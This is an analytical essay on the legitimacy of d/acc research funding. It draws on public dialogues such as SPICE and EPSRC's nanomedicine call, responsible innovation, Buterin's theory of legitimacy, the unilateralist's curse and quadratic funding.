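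### The balloon that never flew

Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) was a British research project that began in 2010. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet by throwing up particles that reflect sunlight. The researchers wanted to know whether people could get the same effect by pumping particles up a 20-kilometre pipe hanging from a giant balloon. According to Parkhill and Pidgeon, most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers. One part would have tested how the balloon and a one-kilometre pipe behaved, probably by pumping only fresh water, and it could not have had any cooling effect.

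SPICE resembles many d/acc projects in that its purpose was protective and the test itself was almost harmless. People disagreed about what it might lead to.

On the advice of peer reviewers, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds much of Britain's university research, held back the money for the test. It set up a stage gate, a checkpoint where a project must meet certain conditions before it receives more money. The SPICE team had to:

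- identify and manage the risks, and show that they were acceptable
- comply with the relevant regulations
- explain clearly what the project was and what it was for
- describe possible uses and effects of the technology, with a plan for reviewing them
- find ways to learn what the public and interested groups thought

A panel met in June 2011 to judge the team's answers. Its members were an atmospheric scientist, an aerospace engineer, an adviser to an environmental group and two social scientists, one of whom, Macnaghten, chaired it. The panel was satisfied with the answers on risks and regulations but wanted more work on the other three conditions, so an ordinary safety review would have allowed the balloon flight. That September EPSRC postponed the test, and more than fifty campaign groups called for its cancellation because they saw the test as a step towards using the technology.

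Matthew Watson, who led the project, called off the test in May 2012. He cited the lack of international rules for such experiments and a possible conflict of interest over a patent application on related technology. Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the team, was more impatient. In Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, he said that EPSRC had still not given the go-ahead and that "we've decided we've had enough of waiting".

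These explanations could both be true, but in neither does a panel weigh the arguments and reject the test. A delay can end a project without anyone deciding to end it or giving reasons, which is awkward for a procedure meant to make choices more accountable. A deadline for the panel's final decision would have helped. The public was also less hostile than the outcome suggests. In workshops about SPICE, almost all participants were willing to let the trial go ahead, although very few were comfortable with putting particles into the stratosphere.

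The panel was still right to ask about more than safety, since the participants were uneasy about future uses of the technology. The patent shows why the question about purposes matters too, since people may judge a climate experiment differently if somebody stands to make money from it. A d/acc funder could use the stage gate in biology, paying for research on a new method but withholding money for publication until outsiders had considered how others might use the method.

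British funders are still cautious about research into reflecting sunlight. The Natural Environment Research Council published a public dialogue on it in May 2026. UKRI's *Public dialogue explores solar radiation modification research* says the research consists of modelling and will not involve deploying the technology. NERC (2026) plans to develop a framework for this research with the government, another public funder and the scientists who already have grants. Participants in the dialogue may therefore influence the rules and the next round of funding, but they were consulted too late to decide whether to fund the first projects.

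### The public and the nanotechnology call

In 2008 EPSRC consulted the public before choosing what to fund in a planned programme on medical uses of nanotechnology, which works with structures measured in billionths of a metre. It had money for only one or two areas. Richard Jones, a physicist who advised the council and sat on the dialogue's steering committee, described the process in *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (2008), on his blog Soft Machines. EPSRC drew on the views of scientists, doctors and companies to list six possible areas, and a consultancy then ran workshops where members of the public compared the six.

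Participants gave top priority to preventing disease and diagnosing it early, followed by better-targeted drugs for serious diseases. One man in Sheffield reasoned that stopping an illness before it got out of control would save more people, and perhaps money. Participants were lukewarm about using nanotechnology to discover drugs, because they thought drug companies would get most of the benefit. They had the most misgivings about "theranostics", small devices inside the body that would measure its chemistry and adjust the treatment automatically.

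The call for proposals covered early diagnosis and targeted drugs, the public's two favourites, and left out theranostics. Corbyn (2008), in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, reported that £15 million was at stake. Jones disliked the headline and pointed out in the comments on Soft Machines' *What the public think about nanomedicine* that the amount of money had not changed. EPSRC also wrote to Times Higher Education, which had run the story, to say that it still accepted proposals in every area of nanotechnology within its remit, so the public had helped to set priorities for one call without closing a field.

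The workshops' influence is hard to judge, since doctors and companies might have chosen early diagnosis anyway. The call's omission of theranostics is better evidence that the workshops mattered. Jones told Corbyn that scientists were "really excited" by the idea, while the public thought it meant "giving over too much control to a gadget". Unlike the citizens at NASA's forums, these participants resisted something many experts wanted.

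Stilgoe, then at the think tank Demos, told Corbyn that the real test would come later, when people could see how different the funded projects looked. The following May, Nanowerk (2009) carried the grants announcement, which describes the programme as taking account of the public's aspirations and concerns. That describes the call and doesn't show whether the research itself was different.

The participants' reasons are as relevant to d/acc as their ranking. They favoured technologies that gave patients more control over their own health. A cheap home test fits that preference well, but a lamp that a building manager switches on for everybody fits it less well, even if the lamp's design is open.

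Doubleday and Teubner (2012), in *Public Dialogue Review*, examined 14 such exercises by British research councils, six of them closely. Council staff had found the nanotechnology ranking useful but valued the reasons behind it more. Ordinary participants are not experts in dividing a budget between research fields, and some members of a forum on environmental change found ranking research topics too difficult. Reasons can also guide decisions about projects that participants never saw. But outsiders can easily check whether a funder followed a ranking, and a funder that collects only reasons has more freedom to choose the convenient ones.

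Participants in the six dialogues generally supported the research, but with conditions. They welcomed businesses as partners but wanted society to set the agenda, and they were sceptical of high-tech answers to complicated social problems. In the geoengineering dialogue, they wanted research to proceed in small steps that scientists could stop. Anyone who releases open designs would find this condition difficult to meet.

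Doubleday and Teubner also found that participants wanted a more open process but did not expect to take part directly in decisions. This is somewhat reassuring for donors, because it suggests that many people would accept less than a vote. However, the organisers had offered participants an advisory role, which may have shaped their expectations. The dialogues also started from the assumption that research was part of the answer, so a participant who wanted to spend the money on nurses had no obvious way to propose it.

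Four of the six dialogues had budgets ranging from £30,000 to £334,000, which a large fund could easily afford. Doubleday and Teubner conclude that dialogues affected decisions only when the decision-makers took part in some way, and that a well-run workshop is not enough. Their generally favourable verdict deserves some caution, since the research councils commissioned the dialogues and Doubleday had worked on the nanotechnology one.

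### Patients' priorities and the trials that took place

Workshops can show what the public says about research, but not how far existing research differs from it. The James Lind Alliance, a British organisation that helps patients and clinicians set research priorities, makes that comparison possible. For each illness, it forms a partnership that collects questions from patients, carers and clinicians, removes those that research has already answered, and holds a workshop to agree on the most important of the rest.

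In 2015 Sally Crowe and colleagues compared the treatments named in 14 partnerships' research priorities with those in registered British trials. Drugs, vaccines and similar products made up 18% of the treatments in the priorities, 37% in non-commercial trials and 86% in commercial trials. Patients and clinicians more often wanted research on things like physical therapy, psychological support and the way services are run.

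Licensing rules explain part of the gap, because drug companies need trials to get a licence, whereas nobody needs a licence for a new way of organising a clinic. The percentages count treatments, not money, so a funder cannot use them to decide how much funding to move from drugs to other treatments. Crowe and several of her colleagues had also worked with the Alliance. Even so, non-commercial trials came much closer to patients' priorities than commercial trials did, which supports Buterin's view that markets neglect things people value.

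A technology fund would not necessarily do better. d/acc's funders also tend to look for products, while a partnership on respiratory infections might well ask for research on sick leave or on how care homes arrange their shifts. Patients' lists also leave out the next pandemic virus, because nobody has fallen ill with it yet. A fund could use such partnerships for colds and flu and other methods for future threats.

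### The European Union's version

According to *Responsible Innovation*, a case study of Owen's work for Britain's national research assessment (REF), the European Commission announced in 2011 that it would organise European research around "responsible research and innovation". The idea became part of Horizon 2020, the EU's nearly €80 billion research programme for 2014 to 2020. The Commission turned it into six themes: public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access, ethics and governance. A dedicated programme, Science with and for Society, received about €460 million, roughly 0.6% of the total budget. Horizon Europe, which followed in 2021, has no separate programme of this kind, and the phrase has become much less prominent in EU policy.

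The six themes were easier to administer than the four duties. An official can count open-access papers or women on a research team, and both are worth having, but a project could do well on such measures without anyone asking whether it should go ahead. Critics call this box-ticking, and the form of the funding encourages it, since each applicant writes a few paragraphs about a project whose purpose somebody has already decided. *Governing beyond the project* recommends that funders examine their own agendas, calls, spaces and evaluations instead of individual projects. The British cases give this advice some support. SPICE's stage gate dealt with a single test and ended in confusion, while the nanotechnology dialogue influenced a funding call and, through it, a group of projects.

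Another complaint is that the duties are vague. *Responsible Innovation (RI) in the midst of an innovation crisis* (von Schomberg and Blok, 2020) describes the guiding idea as steering science towards "societally desirable outcomes". Almost any funder could claim to be doing this, and the phrase does not specify who decides what is desirable. The term "defensive" has the same weakness, although a funder using it must at least name a threat. The vagueness matters less if outsiders can challenge a funder's interpretation, as SPICE's panel could.

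The most serious criticism is that participation may change nothing. Organisers hold public events to make better decisions, but also to build trust, win acceptance for a plan and spread the blame if it fails. An event that merely wins acceptance adds legitimacy only in the descriptive sense. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023 that there was little research on how temporary participation relates to lasting change in research institutions. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence whether cases like the nanotechnology call are typical, and they may be famous because they are rare.

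*Democratization of Quantum Technologies* (Seskir, Umbrello and colleagues, 2022) helps explain how people can call a field democratic while most of the public has no influence over it. The paper separates the front end of innovation, which includes access to education and decisions about funding, from the back end, which includes open publication and accountability. It found that talk of "democratization" in quantum computing came mainly from companies, which used the word in a very narrow sense. d/acc's openness also belongs mostly to the back end.

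International rivalry is a further difficulty. *Exploring the geopolitical limits of responsible innovation and technology assessment* argues that both approaches depend on a liberal world order that is in crisis, and that today's global engineering systems have outgrown them. This may be overstated, since a town can consult residents about lamps regardless of relations between the great powers. But governments worried about security may make research more secretive, and outsiders cannot discuss a project they don't know about. The same pressure threatens funders such as Balvi that insist on open source.

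### Differential technology development as a responsible innovation principle

Some supporters of differential technology development have tried to make it part of the responsible innovation tradition. The Oxford group of Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues restated the idea in *Differential technology development* (2022), the year before Buterin's essay. The paper's original version was subtitled "A responsible innovation principle for navigating technology risks". The group observed that responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time, and proposed looking at how technologies affect one another.

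A funder would look for three kinds of technology to speed up. Defensive technologies limit the harm from another technology, safety technologies make the risky technology less dangerous, and substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk. For climate change, a filter that captures a coal plant's emissions is a safety technology, a solar panel is a substitute, and a balloon like SPICE's might count as defensive. The funder would also consider delaying or stopping work that increases the risk.

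This approach considers the order in which technologies arrive, which the four duties could easily miss. A panel might approve a virus experiment and a vaccine project separately, each for good reasons, without noticing that the vaccine ought to come first. The approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible, a more modest claim than Cremer and Kemp's criticism of such forecasts might suggest.

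In their account, the people who make the choice already control money or rules. They suggest that the principle could guide governments' research funding and regulation, philanthropic funders, and companies' social responsibility policies. Following this advice gives a foundation a better way to choose but doesn't make it answerable to anyone new, whereas a government still answers to voters. Of the four duties, the proposal mainly strengthens anticipation and does little for inclusion.

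The group announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post also titled *Differential technology development*. They write that they considered the name "responsible innovation sequencing" but thought the existing term would fit better into the responsible innovation literature. They thank colleagues at two research centres concerned with the risks of advanced technology, and disclose that Open Philanthropy paid for Sandbrink's doctoral research. Open Philanthropy is a large philanthropic funder, and the work it supported concerns how such funders should choose. The argument may still be right, but reflexivity would require the group and Open Philanthropy to consider how this funding affects their view of who should decide.

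Sandbrink and colleagues later became more modest about the idea. In a December 2023 revision, they replaced "principle" in the subtitle with "consideration". They wrote in the new abstract that the approach is "not a substitute for broader responsible innovation governance" and helps only to generate options for fuller examination. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the journal version, dropped the old name.

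If differential technology development only generates options, then showing that a lamp is defensive only puts it up for discussion, and somebody still has to compare it with other remedies and hear from the people who will live with it. But funders of d/acc often treat the label "defensive" as most of the argument for a grant.

### d/acc on the four dimensions

d/acc does best where one thoughtful person can do the work alone. Buterin discusses possible harms at length and publishes his doubts, and he has changed his programme in response to criticism. But these are habits of his and not rules that bind a fund, so they could disappear if he lost interest or somebody else took over. The early readers he thanks in *My techno-optimism* include technology investors, programmers, an AI safety researcher and volunteers from Balvi. They were well placed to find technical mistakes, and less likely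 to ask what a school cleaner would think of the lamps.

In the table below, "good" means that d/acc's funders regularly carry out the duty in a way that outsiders can check, "partial" that they do so sometimes or informally, and "poor" that they hardly do so at all. By the same standard, EPSRC's nanotechnology call would earn at least "partial" for inclusion, because participants chose from options that others had written, and "good" for responsiveness.

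| Dimension | Score | Evidence in d/acc's favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Partial | Buterin compares the dangers of different technologies, and Owocki would ask whether each product could be turned to offence | Owocki's vetting is still a proposal, and Buterin underestimated the Future of Life Institute's proceeds from his gift at least twentyfold |
| Reflexivity | Partial | Buterin admits that "defence" is an imprecise category and has publicly criticised the results of his own gift | Owocki wants the Ethereum community to fund d/acc partly because success would make Ethereum more valuable |
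| Inclusion | Poor | Buterin polled social media users about AI, and Owocki wants a "participatory" process | The polls did not ask what to fund, and Owocki does not say who would participate or what they could change |
| Responsiveness | Partial | Buterin added legal liability and a possible cut in computing power after criticism from people in AI safety | His critics were mostly experts, no rule obliges a fund to answer the public, and nobody can recall an open design |

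## Pluralism and decentralization as a source of legitimacy

d/acc's poor record on inclusion would be damning for a ministry that decided alone what a country should build. Its supporters can reply that nobody in d/acc has that position. Balvi, Intercept, Coefficient Giving and the investors behind def/acc each decide for themselves, and a researcher whom one of them turns down can try another. On this view the public needs a say most where one body chooses for everybody, and needs it less where many bodies choose and none can stop the others.

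Openness strengthens the reply. If a fund pays for a bad lamp design and publishes it, an engineer who dislikes it can change it without asking anyone. Defensive tools can also leave people freer to refuse. In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers warn their owners when the virus is present, and the outbreak fades although only about 60% of people put on a mask after a warning and stay home when they test positive. Nobody has to force the other 40%. (Heavy air filtering has already slowed the virus in this story, however, and people can't opt out of the air in a shared building.)

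This reply succeeds to the extent that d/acc's funders judge independently and ordinary people can use the freedom that open designs give them.

### Buterin's theory of legitimacy

Buterin developed a theory of legitimacy before he proposed d/acc. *The Most Important Scarce Resource is Legitimacy* (Buterin, 2021) starts with a puzzle about Ethereum's spending. The network was paying the people who secured it about $37.5 million a day, while the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that pays for much of its research, had about $30 million for the whole year. Buterin thought that moving a fifth of the security money to research would obviously do more good, but nobody could simply move it.

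He explains that social agreement controls the money. He defines legitimacy as "a pattern of higher-order acceptance", meaning that people accept an outcome and help carry it out because each expects everyone else to do the same. Driving on the left is legitimate in this sense in Britain, and a driver who prefers the right gains nothing by switching alone.

Buterin's best example is the fight over Steem, a blockchain. In early 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind it, which held about 20% of its coins. Users believed that the company held these coins in trust and should not vote with them, and they voted to make that understanding formal. Sun then won control of the network with the help of coins that exchanges held. In response, the users copied the blockchain under a new name, Hive, but left out the balances that had taken part in the takeover, including Sun's. Enough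 applications moved with them for the copy to survive. Buterin concludes that the company had never really owned the coins, since it could not use them in ways the community rejected.

He lists six ways an outcome or procedure can become legitimate, and says the list is incomplete. The last column applies them to a fund that gives away far-UVC lamps.

| Source | Why people accept the outcome | How the lamps might gain acceptance |
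|---|---|---|
| Brute force | They expect everyone else to give in | The fund floods the market and rival products disappear |
| Continuity | They accepted it yesterday | Stations keep the lamps because they have always had them |
| Fairness | It satisfies a common sense of what is fair | Every district gets lamps on the same terms |
| Process | They accept the procedure that produced it | An elected council votes for the lamps |
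| Performance | They like the results | Infections fall |
| Participation | They helped to choose it | Passengers help to pick the stations |

Buterin says his concept of legitimacy is descriptive, and he gives successful dictatorships as an example of legitimacy by performance. His theory can therefore predict whether people will tolerate d/acc's choices, but it can't show that they ought to.

It also barely addresses outsiders. By his definition, an outcome is legitimate within "some social context", so everyone who holds ether might accept a grant for station lamps that the station's cleaners have never heard of. Unlike Hive's founders, who knew and cared about their dispute and could leave with their property, the cleaners cannot make a second copy of the station.

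Buterin's own reasoning also implies that the need for legitimacy, which restrained Sun, hardly restrains a private donor. He thinks legitimacy matters only where people need to coordinate, because otherwise nobody has to care what others will do. Sun needed other people to go on using his network, but a donor who writes a cheque to a willing laboratory needs only the laboratory. The theory therefore explains both why a blockchain's common money is so hard to spend and why private money is so easy to spend.

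Buterin wanted communities to get public goods funded by favouring projects that contribute to them and shunning copies that don't. As an example of a fair contribution, he suggested that a project give 5% of its spending to the wider Ethereum ecosystem and another 1% to public goods beyond blockchains. Outsiders would benefit but have no part in the decision, and the insiders' own public goods would get five times as much money.

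### A republic of science and a well-ordered one

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic argument for letting many people choose independently. *The Republic of science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares scientists to helpers assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. Helpers who work in sight of one another can see what others have just fitted and look for the next step it makes possible. If they instead report to a head and wait for instructions, only the head makes any real contribution, and the effect of cooperation falls, in Polanyi's words, "to zero".

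Polanyi concluded that any authority that tried to direct scientists centrally would bring progress "virtually to a standstill". He compared how scientists coordinate themselves to the invisible hand of the market. Andreessen makes a similar argument about central planners and buyers.

The argument supports the open half of d/acc. Helpers working on a puzzle can only respond to pieces they can see, so a laboratory that publishes its vaccine work contributes in a way that a secretive company does not. But Polanyi was writing about discovery, and much of d/acc is engineering, where central direction has often worked well, as it did when a government agency put people on the Moon.

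The helpers in Polanyi's puzzle are also all trying to complete the same picture. Scientists in a field mostly share standards for good work, which they enforce through journals and appointments. Someone who wants paid sick leave and someone who wants ultraviolet lamps have different goals. Polanyi's argument gives both of them a reason to leave lamp researchers alone once the research is funded, but it doesn't settle whether lamps should get the money.

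The philosopher Philip Kitcher took up that question in 2001 with an ideal he called "well-ordered science". He thought choosing a research agenda means choosing between values, on which nobody is an expert, so scientists should not choose alone. He also rejected a simple vote on what people happen to want, which he called vulgar democracy, because people often don't know what research could offer them or how it would harm others.

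Kitcher's alternative is an imaginary procedure, described in *Science's Social Responsibility* in Issues in Science and Technology. People representing all perspectives learn about the science, hear one another, and revise their preferences in the hope of agreeing. They decide which problems matter and how much. Impartial experts then estimate the chances of success, a disinterested arbitrator draws up possible agendas, and the deliberators vote for the one that best reflects the community's wishes. In *Science in a Democratic Society*, a review of Kitcher's 2011 book of the same name, Brown explains that Kitcher later extended his account from setting the agenda to accepting, applying, and spreading scientific claims.

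For Kitcher, science is well ordered if its actual decisions match the ones these meetings would have produced, whether or not the meetings take place. A billionaire who consulted nobody could therefore run a well-ordered fund by correctly guessing what the meetings would have decided. This makes Kitcher's ideal a good reply to people who fear that donors will misjudge what others need, but it does little to answer people who object that nobody asked them.

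It is also hard to check whether a decision meets Kitcher's ideal. A funder can claim that ideal deliberators would have picked lamps and a critic can claim they would have picked ventilation, but neither can prove it because the deliberators are hypothetical. For this reason, critics have complained that the ideal supplies no identifiable standard. In *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* (2013), the philosopher Arnon Keren argues that neither Kitcher's own reasons nor the traditional arguments for democracy justify adopting it. The ideal is still useful as a prompt, because funders who cannot imagine what a cleaner on the panel would say learn that they don't understand that person's views well enough.

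Private pluralism differs from both models in how much each view counts. Kitcher would give every perspective a place in the discussion, and Polanyi's scientists gain influence by convincing other scientists, whereas donors gain it by being rich. If nine funds with $5 million each prefer ventilation and one fund with $500 million prefers lamps, about 92% of the money goes to lamps. The number of funders is therefore a poor measure of how widely the power to choose is spread.

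### How independent the funders are

Balvi, CryptoRelief and the Future of Life Institute have separate managers, but Buterin's windfall of meme coins paid for all of Balvi and much of the other two. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's directors, and Juan Benet, who founded the blockchain company Protocol Labs, are among the people Buterin thanks for reviewing *My techno-optimism*.

People can read a friend's draft without adopting his views, and the best evidence of such independence comes from the same small circle. The institute accepted Buterin's coins and spent the proceeds on a strategy he thinks is dangerous, which suggests that people who share a source of money can come to very different conclusions about how to use it.

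Buterin wrote in 2021 that in most blockchain communities one organisation, or at most two or three, far outspent everybody else on public goods. He didn't blame these organisations, but he thought that any small group would fail to see the value of some kinds of work. He hoped that newer programmes such as Gitcoin's grants, which the Ethereum Foundation helped to start, would spread the decisions more widely.

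Donors who hold the same asset also get richer and poorer together. On 5 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) also reported that ether had dropped 15.9% in a day to $1,333.75. At that price, the 16,384 ether that Buterin set aside in January would be worth about $22 million, less than half its January value. If ten funds keep their money in ether, a project that loses one funder in a crash may well lose all ten.

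The wider field is more varied. Intercept and Coefficient Giving don't depend on cryptocurrency, although their money also comes from technology fortunes. A shared outlook may matter more than the source of funding. Buterin lists eight groups whose ideas he thinks d/acc fits, among them effective altruists, libertarians, public health advocates, blockchain advocates, and "solarpunks", who imagine a green high-tech future. Although these groups disagree about plenty of things, most of them think that new technology is a good way to solve social problems. The list includes no trade unions, churches or parents' associations.

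One could test whether funders judge projects independently by comparing their rejections. Applicants benefit from differing judgements if a project that one funder rejects has a fair chance with the next, but they face something close to a single gatekeeper if the same kinds of project fail everywhere. Funders seldom publish their rejections, so outsiders mostly see the projects they approved.

Buterin's experience with Ethereum suggests that people have to work to maintain pluralism. At one time more than 70% of the network ran on a single program called Prysm, so one fault in it could have done great damage. The share later fell below 45%, which Buterin credits to deliberate effort by the community, not to the market. Nielsen doubts more generally that several centres of power will last, because information industries so often end up with one or a few winners. Someone would need to notice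 and respond when one of d/acc's funders became dominant, but nobody currently has that responsibility.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose, though, that ten funders really are independent, and each is deciding whether to pay for the open release of a method for altering viruses. The release would do more harm than good. Each funder is careful and has only a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one pays for it is about 65%.

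The Oxford researchers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone, they will take it more often than they should, even if none of them is reckless, because whoever is most optimistic about it effectively decides for the group.

The same calculation also gives the best argument for having many funders. Suppose each funder has only a 10% chance of seeing the merit of an excellent project that looks odd, such as a vaccine against a disease that few people worry about. Having ten funders instead of one raises the project's chance of getting money from 10% to 65%.

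| Independent judgements | Chance that at least one funder says yes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

If shared networks lead all ten funders to rely on the same adviser, they are effectively making one judgement, and the chance that at least one of them backs a given project returns to 10%. That would protect the public from the virus method but leave the odd vaccine without money. Defenders of pluralism therefore can't credit the funders' independence with rescuing neglected projects while also relying on their shared good sense to block dangerous ones.

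Real funders do better than chance. If each has a 40% chance of backing a good project and a 5% chance of backing a harmful one, then with ten funders deciding independently, the good project has a 99% chance of being funded, but the harmful one still has a 40% chance. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the harm, which could range from a grant wasted on a useless air filter to human extinction if a project released one of Nielsen's "recipes for ruin."

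Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that people in this position lean towards what the group would do, for example by talking to the others first or by following the majority. A simple version for funders would require two independent approvals. With ten funders and a 10% chance of error each, this rule cuts the chance of backing the virus method from 65% to 26%. A good project that each funder has a 40% chance of liking would still be funded 95% of the time. But the unusual vaccine, which each funder has only a 10% chance of appreciating, would also have its chance of funding cut to 26%.

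Requiring joint approval makes sense for releases that nobody can take back, but it would be a mistake for masks, filters and lamp trials, where one enthusiastic donor is enough. The rule would address only the danger that one donor's misjudgement binds everyone. It would not make the choice democratic, because the second signature would come from another funder.

### Open source for people who cannot code

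The right to change an open design is supposed to give people a power that votes would otherwise have to provide. Nielsen doubted that most people could use that right, but he also considered the reply that a superintelligent AI could restore their power, since a person who disliked their browser could tell the AI to rewrite it.

He expected this to help only somewhat, because he thought describing exactly what one wants is a difficult skill, as any film director or art director knows. Since he wrote that in 2023, AI models have become able to write working software from ordinary instructions, so a lack of programming skill is now a much smaller obstacle. His point about description has held up better, since most people who find a payment program confusing could not say which of its privacy settings ought to change, or what the change would expose.

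Decentralization is also easier for software than for hardware. An AI can rewrite a program in an afternoon, but a lamp needs a factory, a safety test and someone with permission to install it in the station. The parents of an asthmatic child can download and even improve the design of the lamp above their child's desk, but that doesn't give them the right to replace the lamp.

Even with software, a changed copy may be worth little if nobody else uses it. Hive survived because applications moved to it. One unhappy Steem user could have copied the same code but would have been the new blockchain's only member. The right to copy gives real power to groups that are large, organised and aware of the problem. A small town can share in that power if it employs an engineer or belongs to an association that does. A donor who wanted open source to spread agency could pay for those engineers as well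 as for the designs.

### What the nine polls compared

Buterin ran nine social media polls, three on each of three platforms, asking whether people would rather delay advanced AI or let one body monopolize it. On each platform, he varied whether the monopolist was a corporation, a government or a multinational body. Delay won every poll, which seems at first to show that the public agrees with him. The polls were small, but he argued that the uniform result made up for this.

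If opinion were evenly split and the polls were independent, all nine would come out the way Buterin's did only about once in 512 tries. But Nielsen objects that Buterin's followers already dislike central control, which would bias all nine polls the same way. More polling of the same followers would reduce the effect of chance but not the bias.

The choice of answers is a bigger problem for the pluralist argument. Respondents could pick a monopoly or a delay, but not the arrangement pluralists favour, with many groups developing the technology at once, so the polls don't show how popular it would have been. Delay also fits poorly with decentralization, since somebody would have to stop every laboratory in the world for ten years. Buterin partly accepts this in *My techno-optimism*. He asks whether the public might prefer an outright ban to licences that leave the work to a few firms. The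 ban would cover extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with exceptions for medicine, and whatever remained legal would have to be open source. Most governments would have to agree to such a ban.

### Many funders and large coalitions

By late 2026 Buterin was applying the argument against monopoly to AI safety. On 3 November, as Ethereum's annual conference Devcon opened in Mumbai, Dobler (2026) reported in *Vitalik Buterin warnt* that Buterin considered it hopeless to try to slow AI and warned that AI safety would end in dominance by a few unless someone offered a different model. This seems more pessimistic than *d/acc*, in which he had sketched hardware that would let international bodies pause AI for a year or two.

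He developed the point later that month in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He argues that the thinkers around the San Francisco AI companies used to look for rules that would be good for everyone to follow (a "large-coalition" outlook), but now ask which small group of good people should win (a "small-coalition" one). He thinks Scott Alexander's plan for a careful company to race ahead is a polite version of the small-coalition outlook. According to EconoTimes, he also argues that if several laboratories adopt the plan, each will see the others as the danger, and they will end up in an arms race. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, since each laboratory relies on its own judgement that it is the safe one.

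Alexander has answered that this misstates his preferences. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), which also opposes his position, quotes him as saying that his first choice is a pause that everyone, including governments, agrees on, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If so, he and Buterin disagree more about what a person may do after agreement fails than about what would be legitimate. d/acc's donors face a milder form of that question whenever they fund something because no government will.

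Building a large coalition is a stricter requirement for d/acc than having many funders, because fifty donors could each act alone, never meet, and leave out everyone who isn't a donor. In the same essay, according to EconoTimes, Buterin objects to plans for sharing AI's wealth within one country because people elsewhere would have no legally binding claim to it. People who benefit from Balvi's vaccines have no binding claim on Balvi either, but they keep the published recipe whatever Balvi decides next. Foreigners would be left with less if a national wealth fund stopped sharing with them.

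His own remedy is only partly decentralized. It combines public access to AI models and widely spread defences with cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. For that oversight to work, countries would have to give authority to some common body.

A dispute over cryptography in early December 2026 shows how hard it is to apply these ideas to a dangerous finding. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger Zvi (2026), reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both made unpublished advances that bear on the security of current encryption. The US National Security Agency advised an immediate move to newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, and AI laboratories and other large companies joined in a public warning. Zvi rejects the rumour that anyone has "cracked" encryption, and some people think the coverage exaggerated the danger.

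d/acc's principles favour publishing. Everyone who keeps money or messages behind encryption has an interest in the findings, volunteers who maintain open-source software can't repair a weakness they can't examine, and two companies and a security agency make a very small coalition. If two laboratories have made such advances, others may soon do so without telling anybody. But a published attack is also a release that nobody can take back, and either company could make it alone. The public warning is a compromise, because it tells people to change their locks without showing how to pick them. It also asks them to trust the judgement of organisations whose evidence they can't see, which is what Buterin held against OpenAI's board in 2023.

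## Quadratic funding and who controls the matching money

When private funders each choose for themselves, the richest usually has the most influence over what gets funded. Quadratic funding is Buterin's best-known attempt to change that. A large donor provides a pool of money, which a formula divides among projects based more on how many people support each one than on how much each person gives. This gives small donors much of the say in how the large donor's money is divided. Gitcoin has used the formula since 2019, so there is a long record to compare with the theory.

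### How the formula works

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, imagine a sponsor who wants to pay for public goods but doesn't know which ones people need. They propose that each project should receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here F is the project's total and each c is one person's gift. The sponsor pays the difference between F and what people gave.

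Suppose 100 people give $1 each. The square root of each gift is 1, the roots add up to 100, and the square of 100 is 10,000. The project gets $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one person gives $100 instead, the root is 10, its square is 100, and the sponsor adds nothing. But if that person opens 100 accounts and gives $1 from each, the project gets $10,000 again.

The formula would reverse the result for the ten funds in the earlier example, where nine gave $5 million each to ventilation and one gave $500 million to lamps. The lamps would receive no matching money because they have only one backer. Ventilation would qualify for a match of $360 million, eight times what its backers gave.

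No sponsor can pay matches like that without limit, so Gitcoin fixes the size of the pool in advance and scales every match down by the same proportion. In the table below, three projects compete for a $5,000 pool. The last column shows what happens if the lamp project's only donor splits the gift among 100 fake accounts.

| Project | Gifts | Match under the full formula | Match from a $5,000 pool | Match if the lamp donor cheats |
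|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation guide | 100 people give $1 | $9,900 | $2,538 | $1,684 |
| Virus test | 25 people give $16 | $9,600 | $2,462 | $1,633 |
| Lamp | 1 person gives $100 | $0 | $0 | $1,684 |

With a fixed pool, the sponsor loses nothing to the cheat. The honest projects and their donors pay instead.

### When the formula gives the best result

Suppose again that 100 people have given $1 each, and that one of them, Ann, considers adding a cent. Under the full formula, her cent would raise the project's total by about a dollar. If her own share of what that dollar buys is worth a cent to her, she breaks even. If the other 99 people each gain as much as she does, the extra dollar produces a dollar's worth of benefit and is just worth spending. Without the match, Ann would have to pay a dollar to get a cent's worth of benefit, so she would keep her money.

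Buterin and colleagues prove in general that, under quadratic funding, if everyone gives the amount that suits them best, each project is funded until one more dollar would add exactly one dollar of total benefit. Ordinary donations leave projects far short of that level because each donor ignores the benefit to others. Majority voting can also fund the wrong amount because it counts every vote equally, however much each voter cares.

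The proof assumes that the organiser can tell real people from fake ones, that donors act independently and know what a project is worth to them, and that society has already distributed its basic resources fairly. The last assumption is a large one because the formula measures benefit by what people will pay. A cleaner with asthma may need clean air more than a programmer does but be able to pay less for it.

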